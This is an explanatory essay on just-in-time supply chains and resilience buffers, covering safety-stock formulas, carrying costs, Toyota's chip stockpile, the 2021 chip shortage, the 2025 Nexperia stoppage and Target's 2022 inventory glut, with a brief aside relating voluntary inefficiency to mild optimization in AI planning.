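# Just-in-time supply chains, resilience buffers and what firms will give up voluntarily

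## What just-in-time saves and what a buffer costs

In a just-in-time factory or supply chain, a firm makes or receives goods only as the next step needs them, so it holds little stock. Toyota developed the method in Japan between the 1930s and the 1960s, and manufacturers elsewhere took it up from the 1980s. About 70% of American manufacturers now use it or something close to it, according to surveys cited in *Spread Too Thin* (Ortiz, 2022), a Federal Reserve discussion paper. A firm that wants protection from disruptions keeps a buffer of stock, capacity or suppliers beyond what normal operation needs. The buffer costs money every year and earns it back only when there is a disruption.

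The supply disruptions of 2020 to 2022 made the cost of a buffer look small, and many firms said they would hold more stock and use more suppliers. Whether they did, and for how long, helps show how much profit competitive firms will voluntarily give up for safety. That amount depends on how much a buffer costs and how much it can be expected to save.

### Just-in-time at Toyota

Kiichiro Toyoda, the founder of Toyota Motor, proposed just-in-time when the company's Koromo plant began work in the late 1930s. Toyota's *The Origins of Just-in-Time* describes the first version. A preparation office gave the machining shop only the blanks for that day's planned cars, the machining shop passed on only the parts it made from them, and assembly built only that number of vehicles. Each department stopped its line once it had made the day's quantity. Thrift was part of the motive, since Toyoda wanted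 to match American productivity with what Toyota calls limited funds and scarce resources. Wartime rationing, which began in 1939, prevented the company from getting the right materials at the right time, and Toyota later suspended the effort.

Just-in-time took its working form in 1954, when Toyota adopted the "supermarket method". Each process takes what it needs from the process before it, which then makes just enough to replace what was taken. A card called a kanban carries the order upstream. Taiichi Ohno, the production chief, extended the system through Toyota's plants in the 1950s and 1960s and to its suppliers in the 1960s and 1970s. It began to spread abroad in earnest in 1984, with a joint venture between Toyota and General Motors in California, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Toyota Production System*. Outside Toyota, the approach is usually called "lean".

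Just-in-time production has always kept some stock. Sugimori, Kusunoki and Cho, writing from inside Toyota in 1977, described holding it to a minimum. Toyota still keeps a small store of parts at each step because a car has more than 30,000 of them, and making them all after an order came in would take months. The company page that explains this also quotes Kiichiro Toyoda's remark that one missing part is enough to stop a car, however many other parts the factory has. He was arguing for close coordination, but his remark also explains why a shortage of one cheap component can cost so much.

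### What stock costs

"Holding inventories is costly," says Thomas Lubik, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, in the bank's *Stocking Up* (2025). Money tied up in inventory produces nothing, and if the inventory is wheat, rats and mice eat some of it.

Much of the saving from just-in-time comes from smaller deliveries. Leaving buffers aside, a plant that uses 100 units a day holds 1,250 on average if it receives 2,500 at a time, and 50 if it receives 100 every day. At $200 a unit, switching to daily deliveries frees $240,000. But every order has a fixed cost in paperwork, transport and machine setup, so small orders save money only if the firm has reduced that cost. Ortiz's model of the economy treats adopting just-in-time as a way to do this. A firm pays once to adopt and a smaller sum to continue, and its orders then tend to cost less to place. His data on listed manufacturers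 are consistent with the model, since adopters went on to hold less stock and sell more.

Carrying cost is the yearly cost of holding stock, which planners express as a percentage of the stock's value. *Cost of Carrying Inventory* (Williams, 2018), a post for a local chapter of the trade association APICS, breaks it down as follows.

| Component | Yearly cost, % of stock value |
|---|---|
| Cost of money | 6–12 |
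| Obsolescence | 6–12 |
| Deterioration and pilferage | 3–6 |
| Clerical work and inventory control | 3–6 |
| Taxes | 2–6 |
| Warehouse expenses | 2–5 |
| Physical handling | 2–5 |
| Insurance | 1–3 |
| Total | 25–55 |

These figures are uncertain. Williams also gives a standard rule of thumb of 15% to 25%, the top of which barely reaches the bottom of his own itemized range, and he does not name the studies behind either. He adds that more than 65% of companies never compute the number and work from rough estimates. In *Inventory Carrying Costs*, Lambert and Mentzer (1979) had already found managers using benchmarks from 12% to 35%, or a textbook 25% that many sources had repeated for thirty years while inflation changed the cost of capital. They believed many firms did not consider the cost at all.

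The actual cost of holding inventory varies with interest rates, rents and taxes. The Logistics Managers' Index, a monthly survey of American supply chain executives in which a reading above 50 means that most see an increase, put inventory costs at a record 91 in March 2022, according to Trading Economics' *United States LMI Inventory Costs*. The lowest reading it gives for 2016 to 2025 is 55.8, in December 2023, so costs were rising even then. Tariffs add to the cost because an importer who brings goods in early pays the duty months before any sale. Many American firms therefore put off their 2026 holiday orders until the last moment, and the resulting rush pushed storage prices up at their fastest pace since 2022, according to Marketplace's *Why warehouse space is getting harder and more expensive to come by* (2026).

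Advocates of lean production also argue that buffers hide problems, a drawback that doesn't appear in a firm's accounts. If a machine makes bad parts, nobody notices for a week when the next worker has a week's supply of good ones, but with an hour's supply the line stops and someone has to fix the machine. In the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Why reduce inventory further?*, Michael Ballé, a writer on lean methods, describes how a teacher from Toyota explained this to the executives of a car-parts supplier by drawing a lake. The water was inventory and the rocks beneath it were problems, which would appear as the level fell. *Want to be Lean?* (Critchley, 2015) lists some of these problems, including rework in the middle of the process, badly organized workplaces and long machine setups. Ballé concludes that a firm should keep cutting stock even when it is already low, to find out what to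 fix next.

Advocates of this advice acknowledge its limits. Ballé observes that when a firm simply slashes stock at year's end, its processes stop delivering, and the editor warns in a note to Critchley's article against cutting inventory too far before improving the system that depends on it. Some still oppose buffers after the pandemic. Byrne (2026), in *'Just in Case' Inventory Is Just More Problems*, calls such stock an unnecessary buffer and maintains that manufacturers who keep it still end up short. The argument is strongest for stock held between two steps of the same factory. It applies much less to a sealed reserve of chips bought in case of a fire at the supplier's plant. Such a reserve does not hide how well the factory runs, though the chips may go out of date.

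### The disruptions of 2020 to 2022

The trouble started with demand. In the spring of 2020, much of the American economy shut for weeks and sales collapsed, so stock piled up relative to sales. Lubik recounts that pent-up demand drained this stock when business reopened. Transport then failed in several places. The container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal for six days in March 2021, dozens of ships queued off Los Angeles and Long Beach that autumn, and a lockdown closed much of Shanghai in the spring of 2022. Semiconductors ran short throughout 2021. That September, the U.S. Department of Commerce asked producers and buyers for figures and found that buyers' median demand was as much as 17% higher than in 2019, while their median stock had fallen from 40 days to less than five. Buyers had not chosen to hold less stock; they could not get the chips they ordered. The department warned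 that, with so little stock, a few weeks' interruption at one foreign chip plant could shut a factory in the United States.

### How planners size safety stock

A firm cannot choose to have no buffer. Hopp and Spearman (2021), in *The lenses of lean*, state as a law of production that some combination of inventory, capacity and time will absorb any variability. If customers arrive irregularly at a sandwich counter, for example, the shop can make sandwiches in advance (inventory), employ more clerks than it needs on average (capacity), or let people queue (time). It can choose the mix, and more of one buffer means less of another, so doubling the spare capacity halves the stock or the waiting. The shop can get by with less of all three only by reducing the variability itself, and Hopp and Spearman interpret Toyota's system as a large-scale way of doing that.

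Safety stock is the part of inventory that a firm holds against uncertain demand and delivery times. The usual formula is:

Safety stock = z × √(L·σd² + d²·σL²)

- d is average demand per day, and σd is its standard deviation, the typical distance of a day's demand from the average.
- L is the average lead time in days, from placing an order to having the goods, and σL is its standard deviation.
- z is the number of standard deviations of protection that the firm wants. It follows from the service level, which is the share of order cycles that should pass without running out. For 95%, z is about 1.645.

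The first term under the root is the variance of demand over the lead time, because the variances of L independent days add up. The second term converts delay into units, since each day a delivery is late uses up d more of them. Adding the two terms is valid if demand and lead time vary independently, and reading z from a standard table requires both to roughly follow a bell curve. ASCM's *Safety Stock*, a guide by the supply chain managers' professional association, states both conditions.

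Suppose that demand averages 100 units a day with a standard deviation of 20, and that the lead time averages 25 days with a standard deviation of 5. The first term, for variation in demand, is 25 × 400 = 10,000, and the second, for variation in lead time, is 10,000 × 25 = 250,000. The square root of their sum is about 510, and multiplying by 1.645 gives a buffer of about 839 units, a little over eight days' demand. Doubling the standard deviation of the lead time to 10 days raises the buffer to about 1,653 units, while doubling the standard deviation of demand instead raises it to only about 886. In this example, unreliable delivery accounts for almost all of the buffer, so a firm whose suppliers become erratic needs much more stock even if its customers' demand has not changed.

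Each further increase in service level costs more than the last. The same firm needs about 653 units at 90% and about 1,045 at 98%. ASCM suggests that a firm with expensive goods accept the lower level and arrange in advance to cover shortages by other means, such as air freight. One company in its guide cut its total costs this way.

The formula works for ordinary variation in trade but offers little guidance for a rare, long stoppage. If a fire at the supplier's plant delays a delivery by six months, the firm needs about 18,000 units and has 839. With a standard deviation of five days, a 180-day delay is 36 standard deviations from the average and has almost no chance of happening under a bell curve. Including the fire in the data does not help much. If one delivery in a hundred came 180 days late, the standard deviation of the lead time would rise to nearly 19 days and the formula would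 give a buffer of about 3,060 units, or a month's supply. That is far more than the firm needs for the other 99 deliveries and a sixth of what it needs for the late one.

The service level is a poor guide here too. It measures how often a firm runs out of stock but not for how long, so a shortage of an afternoon counts the same as one of half a year. The assumption that demand and lead time vary independently also fails in a general crisis, when delays lengthen just as buyers rush to order. When the two are related, ASCM's method is to add their safety stock requirements in full, which raises the total in the example from 839 to 987 but doesn't resolve the main difficulty. The method has flaws even in calm conditions. *Determining Safety Stock in the Presence of Stochastic Lead Time and Demand*, a paper in *Management Science*, works through cases in which the standard procedure misses its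 target widely even though the planner knows the distributions of both demand and lead time exactly.

Hopp and Spearman separate planning for rare disruptions from stocking for everyday variation. They imagine a group of bakeries that buy cinnamon chips from one supplier. Each should stock enough for busy weeks and burnt loaves, but not six months' worth in case the supplier's plant burns down, because keeping that much of every ingredient would take too much room. For moderate risks, the bakeries can agree to lend to one another. For remote ones, they can wait until a disruption happens, then look for another supplier or stop making cinnamon bread for a while. Standing buffers are the most expensive response and suit disruptions that are both likely and severe.

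### When a buffer pays for itself

For example, a firm might consider buying $10m of extra stock of a critical part. At a carrying cost of 20%, the middle of the rule of thumb, the stock costs $2m a year. If the supplier fails, the stock prevents a stoppage that would cost $30m. It therefore pays for itself, on average, if the yearly chance of a stoppage is greater than 1 in 15. At a chance of 10% a year, the stock prevents $3m of expected loss and leaves the firm $1m a year better off. At 3%, it prevents only $0.9m, and the firm gives up $1.1m a year.

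If the chance is 10%, the firm is practising self-insurance, because it expects the buffer to repay its cost through losses avoided. If the chance is 3% and the firm knows this but buys the stock anyway, with no rule requiring it to, it is practising voluntary inefficiency, because it expects to earn less as a result. The distinction depends on what the firm expects when it decides. A manager who wrongly believes the chance is 10% is still self-insuring, and a firm whose voluntary buffer happens to save it in the second year is still practising voluntary inefficiency, even though it was lucky.

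The distinction matters for AI planning systems because some safety proposals, such as mild optimization, may require a firm to accept lower expected profit. Under mild optimization, a system looks for a good enough plan instead of pushing for the best-scoring one. Self-insurance shows only that firms will buy safety when they expect it to pay for itself, so the relevant precedent is a firm that knowingly kept a buffer at a loss.

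An outsider can seldom tell whether a firm's buffer is a sacrifice or pays for itself. That depends on the carrying cost, the chance of a stoppage and the loss it would cause, and the firm itself may only be guessing at all three. As the carrying cost rises from 12% to 35%, the range Lambert and Mentzer give, the break-even point in the example moves from one stoppage in 25 years to about one in nine. The size of the loss is just as uncertain. If an analyst puts the damage at $30m but managers put it at $67m because they fear a stoppage would also drive away customers for good, then by the managers' estimate the stock breaks even at a 3% yearly chance of a stoppage, and at that chance they are not making the sacrifice the analyst sees.

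The probability is the hardest of the three to estimate, because rare events leave few records. Ten years without a stoppage would happen about 74% of the time if the yearly chance were 3%, and still 35% of the time if it were 10%, so a firm can learn little from a quiet decade about whether its buffer was worth having. A recent crisis is more likely to change its estimate. Ortiz notes that American inventories rose after each of the last two recessions and takes this as a sign that firms reassess the risks of thin stock after a large shock. A firm that raises its estimate from 3% to 10% after a crisis, then lets it slip back as memory fades, will build a buffer and later run it down without intending to give up any profit.

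The amount of stock firms hold is not enough to show why they hold it. Lubik points out that a business knows its own supply and demand, but economists looking at the totals usually cannot tell which of the two moved inventories in a given month. American warehouses were full in November 2026 because importers had put off paying the tariffs for as long as they could and had then all ordered at once, though the high stocks could have been mistaken for a return to caution.

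## Toyota's chip stockpile and the carmakers that had none

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck northeastern Japan and cut Toyota off from many of its suppliers. Its production that April was 78% lower than a year earlier, according to a paper by Hirofumi Matsuo of Kobe University cited by the trade publication Supply Chain Dive. Output took four months to return to normal in Japan and six months elsewhere. Toyota, which had invented just-in-time, then arranged a stockpile of chips, and it still had one when the next major shortage came ten years later. Most of its rivals had nothing comparable in 2021. They promised to do better, but several ran short of chips again in 2025.

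### The plan Toyota made after 2011

In the first weeks after the earthquake, Toyota had engineers ready to repair suppliers' plants but often did not know where the plants were. It knew its direct suppliers but not the firms that supplied them. *How Toyota kept making cars when the chips were down* (Barrett, 2021) quotes Jeffrey Liker, who wrote a book on Toyota's methods, as saying that managers did not have these firms' names, telephone numbers or addresses. The managers worked from a war room, phoning around and sticking notes to the walls.

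Toyota estimated that it might have trouble getting more than 1,200 parts and materials, and it listed 500 priority items whose supply it needed to secure, including chips from Renesas, a Japanese maker that had lost the use of one plant for three months. *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*, a March 2021 Reuters report by Shirouzu, cites four people, two of them Toyota engineers, who said Toyota then required suppliers to hold two to six months of chips for it under a business continuity plan. The amount depended on how long each chip took to arrive after an order. Toyota's finance chief, Kenta Kon, gave a lower range of one to four months that year.

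Toyota's rule is to hold enough chips to last as long as new ones take to arrive. Unlike the usual safety stock formula, it does not use probabilities.

Toyota relies on other companies to hold the chips: chip traders, chipmakers such as Renesas and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing, and parts suppliers such as Denso, which the Toyota group partly owns. Harman, which makes car audio and display systems, was one of the companies bound by the plan. It had to put Toyota first and hold enough chips to keep supplying its systems for four months or more. By November 2020 Harman was already short of processors and power-management chips.

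Toyota expects a supplier to lower the price of a part each year that a car model stays in production, and it gives back some of the reduction to pay for the supplier's chip stock. Suppose a supplier sells a display for $100 and owes Toyota a $3 cut this year. If holding four months of chips costs the supplier 50 cents per display, Toyota can settle for a cut of $2.50.

This makes the buffer hard to see from outside. Toyota pays for it through slightly higher parts prices, and other companies hold the chips, so Toyota's accounts can show little inventory while its supply chain holds months of stock. Shirouzu does not say what portion Toyota returns, and suppliers may be bearing some of the cost.

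As well as stock, the plan includes a database Toyota built, called Rescue, that maps its suppliers and their suppliers. Toyota's head of procurement said this had cut the time to find the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours. The company also buys the same part from different suppliers for different makes of car, which it calls parallel sourcing, so that it can move orders if one supplier fails. It gives suppliers a firm production plan for several months ahead, sometimes with a three-year forecast, and regularly reviews which chips could replace others.

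### The chip shortage of 2021

In February 2021, Toyota surprised investors by announcing that the chip shortage would not significantly disrupt its output. The shortage had forced Volkswagen, General Motors (GM), Ford, Honda and Stellantis to slow or stop some production. Toyota raised its planned output for the fiscal year ending that March and lifted its profit forecast by 54%.

The gap widened in the spring, after a cold snap shut chip plants in Texas and a fire stopped one of Renesas's plants in Japan. GM cut production by 278,000 vehicles through May, and Ford had to halve its global output in the second quarter. Toyota largely kept to its plan until May and expected to lose 20,000 vehicles in Japan to chip-related closures, less than 1% of its yearly production there. A carmaker that can deliver when its rivals cannot wins customers from them, and in the second quarter, Barrett reports,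 Toyota sold more vehicles in North America than any other carmaker, taking the lead GM had held since 1998.

The 54% is a poor measure of the stockpile's value. The forecast covered a year that was mostly over before chips became scarce, and much of the increase probably came from the recovery in car sales. Toyota had also designed and made some of its own chips since 1989, and its engineers could judge which substitutes would work. Phil Amsrud, an analyst at IHS Markit, pointed to financial ties between Toyota and Renesas that he thought few other carmakers had with their chip suppliers. Kon credited Toyota's speed in assessing alternative parts and the long hours Renesas's workers put in after the fire. Two of Shirouzu's sources worried that Toyota was giving up some of its chip expertise, because it had transferred its chip plant to Denso in 2019.

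Still, the stockpile must have mattered a good deal. Knowing which chip could replace another helps little when both are sold out, and the person familiar with Harman thought Toyota was the only carmaker properly equipped for the shortage.

### Toyota's own production cuts

Barrett's article, published on August 2, 2021, quoted a consultant who said that a chip shortage lasting more than three months was just poor supply-chain management. On August 19, Toyota announced that it would build about 540,000 vehicles in September, 360,000 fewer than planned. The cut of about 40% meant stopping 27 production lines at 14 Japanese plants for up to 22 days, according to The Japan Times (2021).

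Three weeks later, Toyota cut planned production by another 70,000 vehicles for September and 330,000 for October. It also lowered its production forecast for the fiscal year from 9.3 million vehicles to 9 million, according to Toyota's *Changes to Production Plans for September and October 2021* (2021). It built 512,765 vehicles in September, 39% fewer than a year before. That was a steeper fall than Honda's 30% or Nissan's 28%, according to Bloomberg's *Toyota's global output plunges on Southeast Asia supply-chain issues* (2021).

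Toyota was still losing output a year later. It had planned to build about 900,000 vehicles a month in the autumn of 2022, but it lowered the October figure to 800,000 because of the chip shortage, and then to about 750,000.

The stockpile failed to prevent these cuts partly because Toyota was short of other parts too. In its September 2021 announcement, Toyota mainly blamed Covid outbreaks at suppliers in Southeast Asia, where lockdowns had shut factories, and mentioned tight chip supplies second.

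The shortage also outlasted the stock. If a firm has B months of stock and deliveries fall short of its needs by a fraction s, the stock lasts B/s months. Four months of chips cover a complete stoppage for four months, a 40% shortfall for ten months or a 10% shortfall for more than three years. Harman was short of chips by November 2020, and Toyota was still cutting production for lack of chips in October 2022. Over two years, four months of stock can make up a shortfall of only about 17%. A firm also cannot easily refill its reserve while the shortage lasts, because it needs nearly every chip that arrives for the cars it is building.

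A buffer of this size postpones a loss and gives the firm time to find other supplies. It was still valuable to Toyota in 2021. The company kept selling cars through the months when rivals had few to sell, and it kept its operating profit forecast at 2.5 trillion yen even as it lowered its production forecast. But Toyota had modeled the plan on an earthquake, after which suppliers repair their plants and deliveries resume. The plan was much less suited to a shortage in which demand for chips exceeded what the industry could make.

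### What other carmakers promised

Rivals began to study Toyota during the shortage. Carmakers had mostly left chips to their parts suppliers, but Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, suggested in April 2021 that Ford would deal with chipmakers directly to "eliminate vulnerabilities". GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, said in June that GM might do the same. Volkswagen, BMW and Mercedes-Benz became founding partners in Catena-X, a shared European database of suppliers that resembles Toyota's Rescue. Barrett reports that some customers of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, went further and signed long-term orders that they could not cancel.

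Julie Boote, a car industry analyst at Pelham Smithers Associates, recalled in 2025 that carmakers had also said after the last crisis that they would hold several months' worth of chips.

Only non-cancellable orders clearly put money at risk. Farley and Jacobson described intentions, and neither gave an amount of stock or a date in the remarks Barrett reports. A database can help a carmaker locate a supply problem, but it doesn't supply parts. Direct contracts made most sense for microcontrollers, the small processors that run functions such as braking and steering. These had been especially scarce in 2021, but the next stoppage involved much simpler chips that carmakers had hardly discussed.

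### The Nexperia stoppage

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes diodes, transistors and basic logic chips that sell for fractions of a penny each. Hazarika (2025), writing for S&P Global Mobility, puts its share of the world market for simple car chips at about 5% by revenue but much higher by number. A single car often contains hundreds of these chips. Nexperia makes silicon wafers, the discs that carry the chips, in Hamburg and Manchester as well as in China. But about 70% of its capacity for finished products was at one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which packages and tests the chips.

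The trouble began with a dispute over who should control Nexperia, which belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group. The United States had placed Wingtech under export restrictions in December 2024, and on September 29, 2025, it extended such restrictions to the majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted groups. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia at about the same time, citing poor governance and the risk that its technology would pass to its Chinese owner. On October 4, China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain finished products without a license. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, three days later.

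The company then split in practice. According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), managers in China stopped taking instructions from the Netherlands, and the head office suspended wafer shipments to Dongguan because the Chinese unit refused to pay for them. A Chinese professor of international relations, quoted in Reuters' *How Nexperia crisis disrupted auto supply chains all over again?* (2025), said the Dutch had only taken over "an office building". The Reuters article draws on interviews with a dozen people, including executives, suppliers and chip distributors.

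Nissan was among the first carmakers affected by the stoppage. At the end of October it had only enough chips to last into the first week of November (Leussink and Shiraki, *Toyota does not face immediate chip shortage from Nexperia, CEO says*, 2025). It then cut output at its Kyushu plant by 900 vehicles in one week and planned to cut another 1,400 two weeks later (Free Malaysia Today, *Nissan to cut more output at Kyushu plant on chip supply troubles*, 2025). It also set aside 25 billion yen ($163m) for supply risks, partly because of Nexperia, according to a news story carried by LexisNexis.

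Honda suffered far more. It had relied on Nexperia alone for certain chips, The Asia Business Daily reports, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Honda temporarily shut a plant in Mexico and slowed production in the United States and Canada, and its global output in November was 33.7% lower than a year earlier, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Automakers' Global Production Down 6.4 Pct in Nov* (2025). Its finance chief told investors that Honda would lose 110,000 vehicles in North America to the shortage, WardsAuto reports. Honda estimated the damage at 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion, according to Jiji Press' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025).

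That estimate came in early November. Honda had expected production to start recovering late that month. Instead it announced further stoppages in Japan and China around the new year, according to SupplyChainBrain, and its three plants with a Chinese partner did not restart until January 19.

Bosch, the German parts maker, was buying about €200m of Nexperia products a year and at first did not have enough alternatives ready. It cut working hours at some factories. A person Reuters interviewed said Bosch and three other German suppliers, Aumovio, ZF and Hella, were days away from halting some production when China let some exports resume in November, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. Hella said it had kept its supply chain stable.

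Although the chips were cheap, they were hard to replace. Many are soldered onto larger components, such as the modules that manage a car's electric power, and parts that look identical can behave differently in a vehicle. Before a carmaker accepts a new source, the supplier typically has to submit design documents, material certificates, measurements and control plans and produce approved samples, according to Supply Chain Dive. Testing can add months. One person in the industry told Reuters that approving substitutes at Hella could take up to a year. Nexperia's range was also so broad that a buyer was unlikely to find one company that could replace all of it, as S&P Global's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* points out.

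By October 31, less than a month after the export ban, Denso had reported that 99% of the Nexperia chips it used were general-purpose products that it had replaced through other suppliers. It was adjusting designs to replace the other 1%. Chiang and Hsiao, in *Toyota, suppliers weather Nexperia chip export halt with minimal disruption*, add that Denso had expected the interruption and built up ample stock. Other companies in Toyota's network also reported little effect, though one of them, Toyoda Gosei, used few Nexperia chips. Jiji Press reported that Toyota's own output fell by more than 5% in November but gave no cause.

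The difference between Denso's few weeks and Hella's possible year probably came from how much work each had done beforehand. A firm with an approved second source can change its orders at once, while a firm without one needs enough stock to last until a new source passes testing. Three or four months of chips would not have covered a year of testing. In the Nexperia case, stock and alternative suppliers worked together, so it is hard to credit Toyota's record to either alone.

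Like Toyota, GM and Tesla had less trouble than Honda and some European manufacturers. A senior executive at a large Japanese parts maker told Nikkei that the damage depended on how far a company relied on a single supplier, and GM had long spread its purchases among suppliers. The European carmakers' association said that BMW, Renault, Volkswagen and Volvo had reserve stocks of chips, but warned that production lines could stop if these ran out. Some buffers therefore existed in 2025. It is less clear that they came from the promises of 2021, since Hazarika observes that the stocks in distribution channels, which gave the industry some time, were never meant as strategic reserves.

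### Nexperia in 2026

The Dutch government backed down from its takeover in November 2025, but the company remained divided. In February 2026, the court in Amsterdam found valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been properly managed and ordered an investigation. In May, Wingtech filed suit in China against Nexperia and three of its managers for 8 billion yuan, and in August a Chinese court froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia has now sued Wingtech in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Wingtech rejects the claim, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper.

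Meanwhile, each side has been replacing what it used to get from the other. The Chinese unit announced in August that it had secured a domestic supply of wafers after 330 days without deliveries from abroad, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). The Dutch side has been adding capacity outside China. In May it was supplying many products as usual and expected the rest to return to normal gradually over the year, according to Nexperia's *Company message* (2026). Li (2026), in *One Nexperia, two supply chains?*, sees the company heading toward separate Chinese and European networks. That could give a carmaker two sources instead of one, though it would have to check the quality of each. In November 2025 the Dutch side was refusing to guarantee chips from the Chinese plant.

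Chip supply for cars had still not returned to normal by November 2026. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said at a trade fair that the company was "totally oversubscribed" and that the car industry was suffering "quite heavily". This time the cause was demand from AI data centers. According to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026), some of Nexperia's competitors have moved capacity away from the cheap chips that cars need, and the head of STMicroelectronics reported that contract manufacturers were doing the same.

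Those competitors are the obvious source of substitutes. In 2025 only one supplier was in trouble, so a carmaker could buy elsewhere. An industry-wide shortage is more like the one in 2021, and an approved second supplier is not much help if it has no chips to spare. A few months of stock would not last through it either if the data centers keep buying.

Toyota, Honda and an association of parts makers are leading a plan to share data on chips with about 20 suppliers, none of them Chinese chipmakers, according to Dealership Guy (2026), which cites Nikkei. The plan should cover 80% to 90% of the chips that Japanese carmakers use. It is an early-warning system, like Rescue and Catena-X, and does not itself add any stock.

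### Whether three years was enough time

In October 2025, Nissan's chief performance officer, Guillaume Cartier, anticipated the criticism that carmakers had learned nothing. He asked Reuters whether anyone believed a company could change all its supply in three years.

He had a point. In October 2022, three years earlier, even Toyota was cutting production because it lacked chips, and a carmaker without enough chips for its assembly lines could hardly stockpile them. A rush to stock up would also have made the shortage worse, as S&P Global thinks it did in 2021. Redesigning parts takes even longer. If approving one substitute can take up to a year, a company with hundreds of chips in each car cannot quickly approve a second source for all of them, and its engineers also have new models to work on.

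But Cartier was answering a stronger demand than his critics made. Boote complained about inventory, and a firm can add stock without changing suppliers by ordering more of the same part than it uses until the reserve is full. With ordinary chips, firms should have been able to do that in three years once supplies recovered. Nissan had about a week's worth left at the end of October, less than four weeks after the ban.

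Honda's response also weakens the defense. It planned to start installing chips from other suppliers in mid-January 2026, a little over three months after China's export ban. Those chips may have been the easiest to replace, and Honda was under great pressure. Still, it had depended on one supplier for parts that it could begin buying elsewhere within months. Toyota had ten years between the earthquake and the 2021 shortage, so its record in that shortage does not show how fast a rival could have copied it. The speed of Denso's switch in 2025 is better evidence that companies can have substitutes ready for ordinary chips.

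More likely, carmakers were preparing for a different kind of trouble. Nexperia's chips were so cheap and plentiful that one European carmaker did not normally arrange alternative supplies, a person at the company told Reuters. The 2021 shortage had drawn attention to microcontrollers and to the risk of fires and storms. "No one prepared for geopolitical disruption, and they're still not prepared," said Ambrose Conroy, a consultant who advises carmakers.

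Cheap parts that a car cannot be built without are the best candidates for a buffer, because they cost little to stock and a shortage of any one of them can stop production. If a car contains 500 chips at a penny each, the chips cost $5, and keeping four months' supply at an annual carrying cost of 20% adds about 33 cents per car built. Honda's estimated loss was roughly $9,000 for each of the 110,000 vehicles it did not build.

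Three months of Bosch's Nexperia purchases would have been €50m of stock, which would cost about €10m a year to hold at the same rate. But nobody knew in advance that Nexperia would be the supplier to fail, so a company that wants to be safe against the next surprise has to stock many parts that will never run short. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of Ankura Consulting predicted that carmakers would start talking about resilience again and then discover "how expensive it is".

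### Toyota's "classic lean solution"

Toyota sees its stockpile as consistent with just-in-time. A spokesman told Shirouzu in 2021 that the continuity plan was "a classic lean solution". He said lean inventories are partly meant to make a company sensitive to risks in its supply chain, so that it can find the most dangerous bottlenecks and work out how to avoid them. On this view, the earthquake exposed a bottleneck that Toyota could not remove, because nobody could make chips quickly, so the company stockpiled chips and kept little stock elsewhere.

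If so, the stockpile is self-insurance, since Toyota would expect it to repay its cost. The spokesman had an incentive to describe it that way in March 2021, when the plan was a success and journalists were asking why a lean company had a hoard of chips. He gave no figures, but a rough estimate suggests he was right.

Barrett puts the market for car chips at $35 billion a year, and Amsrud estimated real demand for cars in 2021 at about 90 million, which works out to just under $400 of chips per car. Holding four months' supply at a carrying cost of 20% would cost about $26 per car, or about $230 million a year for a company that makes 9 million cars. Toyota would recover that cost by avoiding the loss of a fairly small number of vehicles.

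Honda's losses allow a better test. Honda expected to ship 3.34 million vehicles that year. On the same assumptions, a company shipping that many would pay about $87m a year to hold a four-month stock of every chip it used. If the stock had prevented the whole $1 billion loss, one such stoppage every 11 or 12 years would have covered its cost. At a carrying cost of 35%, the top of the range that managers gave Lambert and Mentzer, it would take one every six or seven years. Carmakers had two serious chip shortages in the five years to 2025.

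Two shortages are too few to show how often they occur, and four months of stock might have prevented only part of Honda's loss. Chips can also become obsolete when a model changes. Even with generous allowances for this, the stock looks like something a company interested only in profit might well have bought. The carmakers that went without it probably underestimated the risk or had not thought about these parts at all. There is little sign that they judged the buffer worthwhile for safety but too costly for their shareholders. There is also no sign that Toyota was paying for more protection than it thought worth the money. It limited its list to 500 items, matched its chip stock to delivery times and kept the rest of its factories lean.

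## Two companies with extra stock: Target in 2022 and SIG in 2026

Toyota was almost certain to use the chips in its stockpile sooner or later. A company that cannot be sure of selling what it buys takes a bigger risk when it adds stock. In the spring of 2022 Target, an American chain of nearly 2,000 general stores, had a glut of goods that its customers no longer wanted, and its profits fell sharply as it cleared them. Four years later SIG, a Swiss maker of food and drink cartons, deliberately added stock during the Iran war, and its profit margin and share price rose. Probably only part of either company's extra stock was a buffer, so these results do not show that buffers ruined Target's year or that they cost SIG nothing.

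### Target's surplus

On May 18, 2022, Target reported that it had 43% more inventory than a year earlier, while its revenue had grown by only 4%. It therefore held nearly 38% more stock per dollar of sales. Its shares fell 25% that day, their worst fall since the crash of 1987. Higher costs had also sharply reduced first-quarter profit (Bangor Daily News, 2022), so the fall in the shares does not measure the cost of the surplus alone.

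Walmart had reported a similar problem the day before. Its inventory had grown by about a third while revenue grew 2.4%, and its shares fell 11%. Two of the country's largest general retailers overstocked in the same quarter, so the cause was more likely a change in what shoppers were buying than bad management at either company.

Target had expected its second-quarter operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, to be in a wide range around 5.3%. Three weeks later it cut the forecast to about 2%, according to Retail Dive. On quarterly revenue of about $25bn, that is roughly $800m less operating profit. On June 7, Target (2022) said it would mark down more goods, remove excess inventory and cancel orders. It cancelled mainly home goods and clothing, and wanted to clear the old stock before the fall and holiday seasons. It also planned to rent or build more storage near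 American ports, raise some prices to cover transport and fuel, and work with suppliers to shorten distances and delivery times.

Discounts are expensive because they come out of a thin margin. If a retailer buys a lamp for $60 and plans to sell it for $100, a 40% discount wipes out the gross profit, and the store still has to pay for space and staff. Keeping the lamp also costs money and takes up room the store needs for goods that will sell. Target's chief executive, Brian Cornell, argued that acting fast would benefit shareholders over time, and the company forecast a margin of about 6% for the second half of the year.

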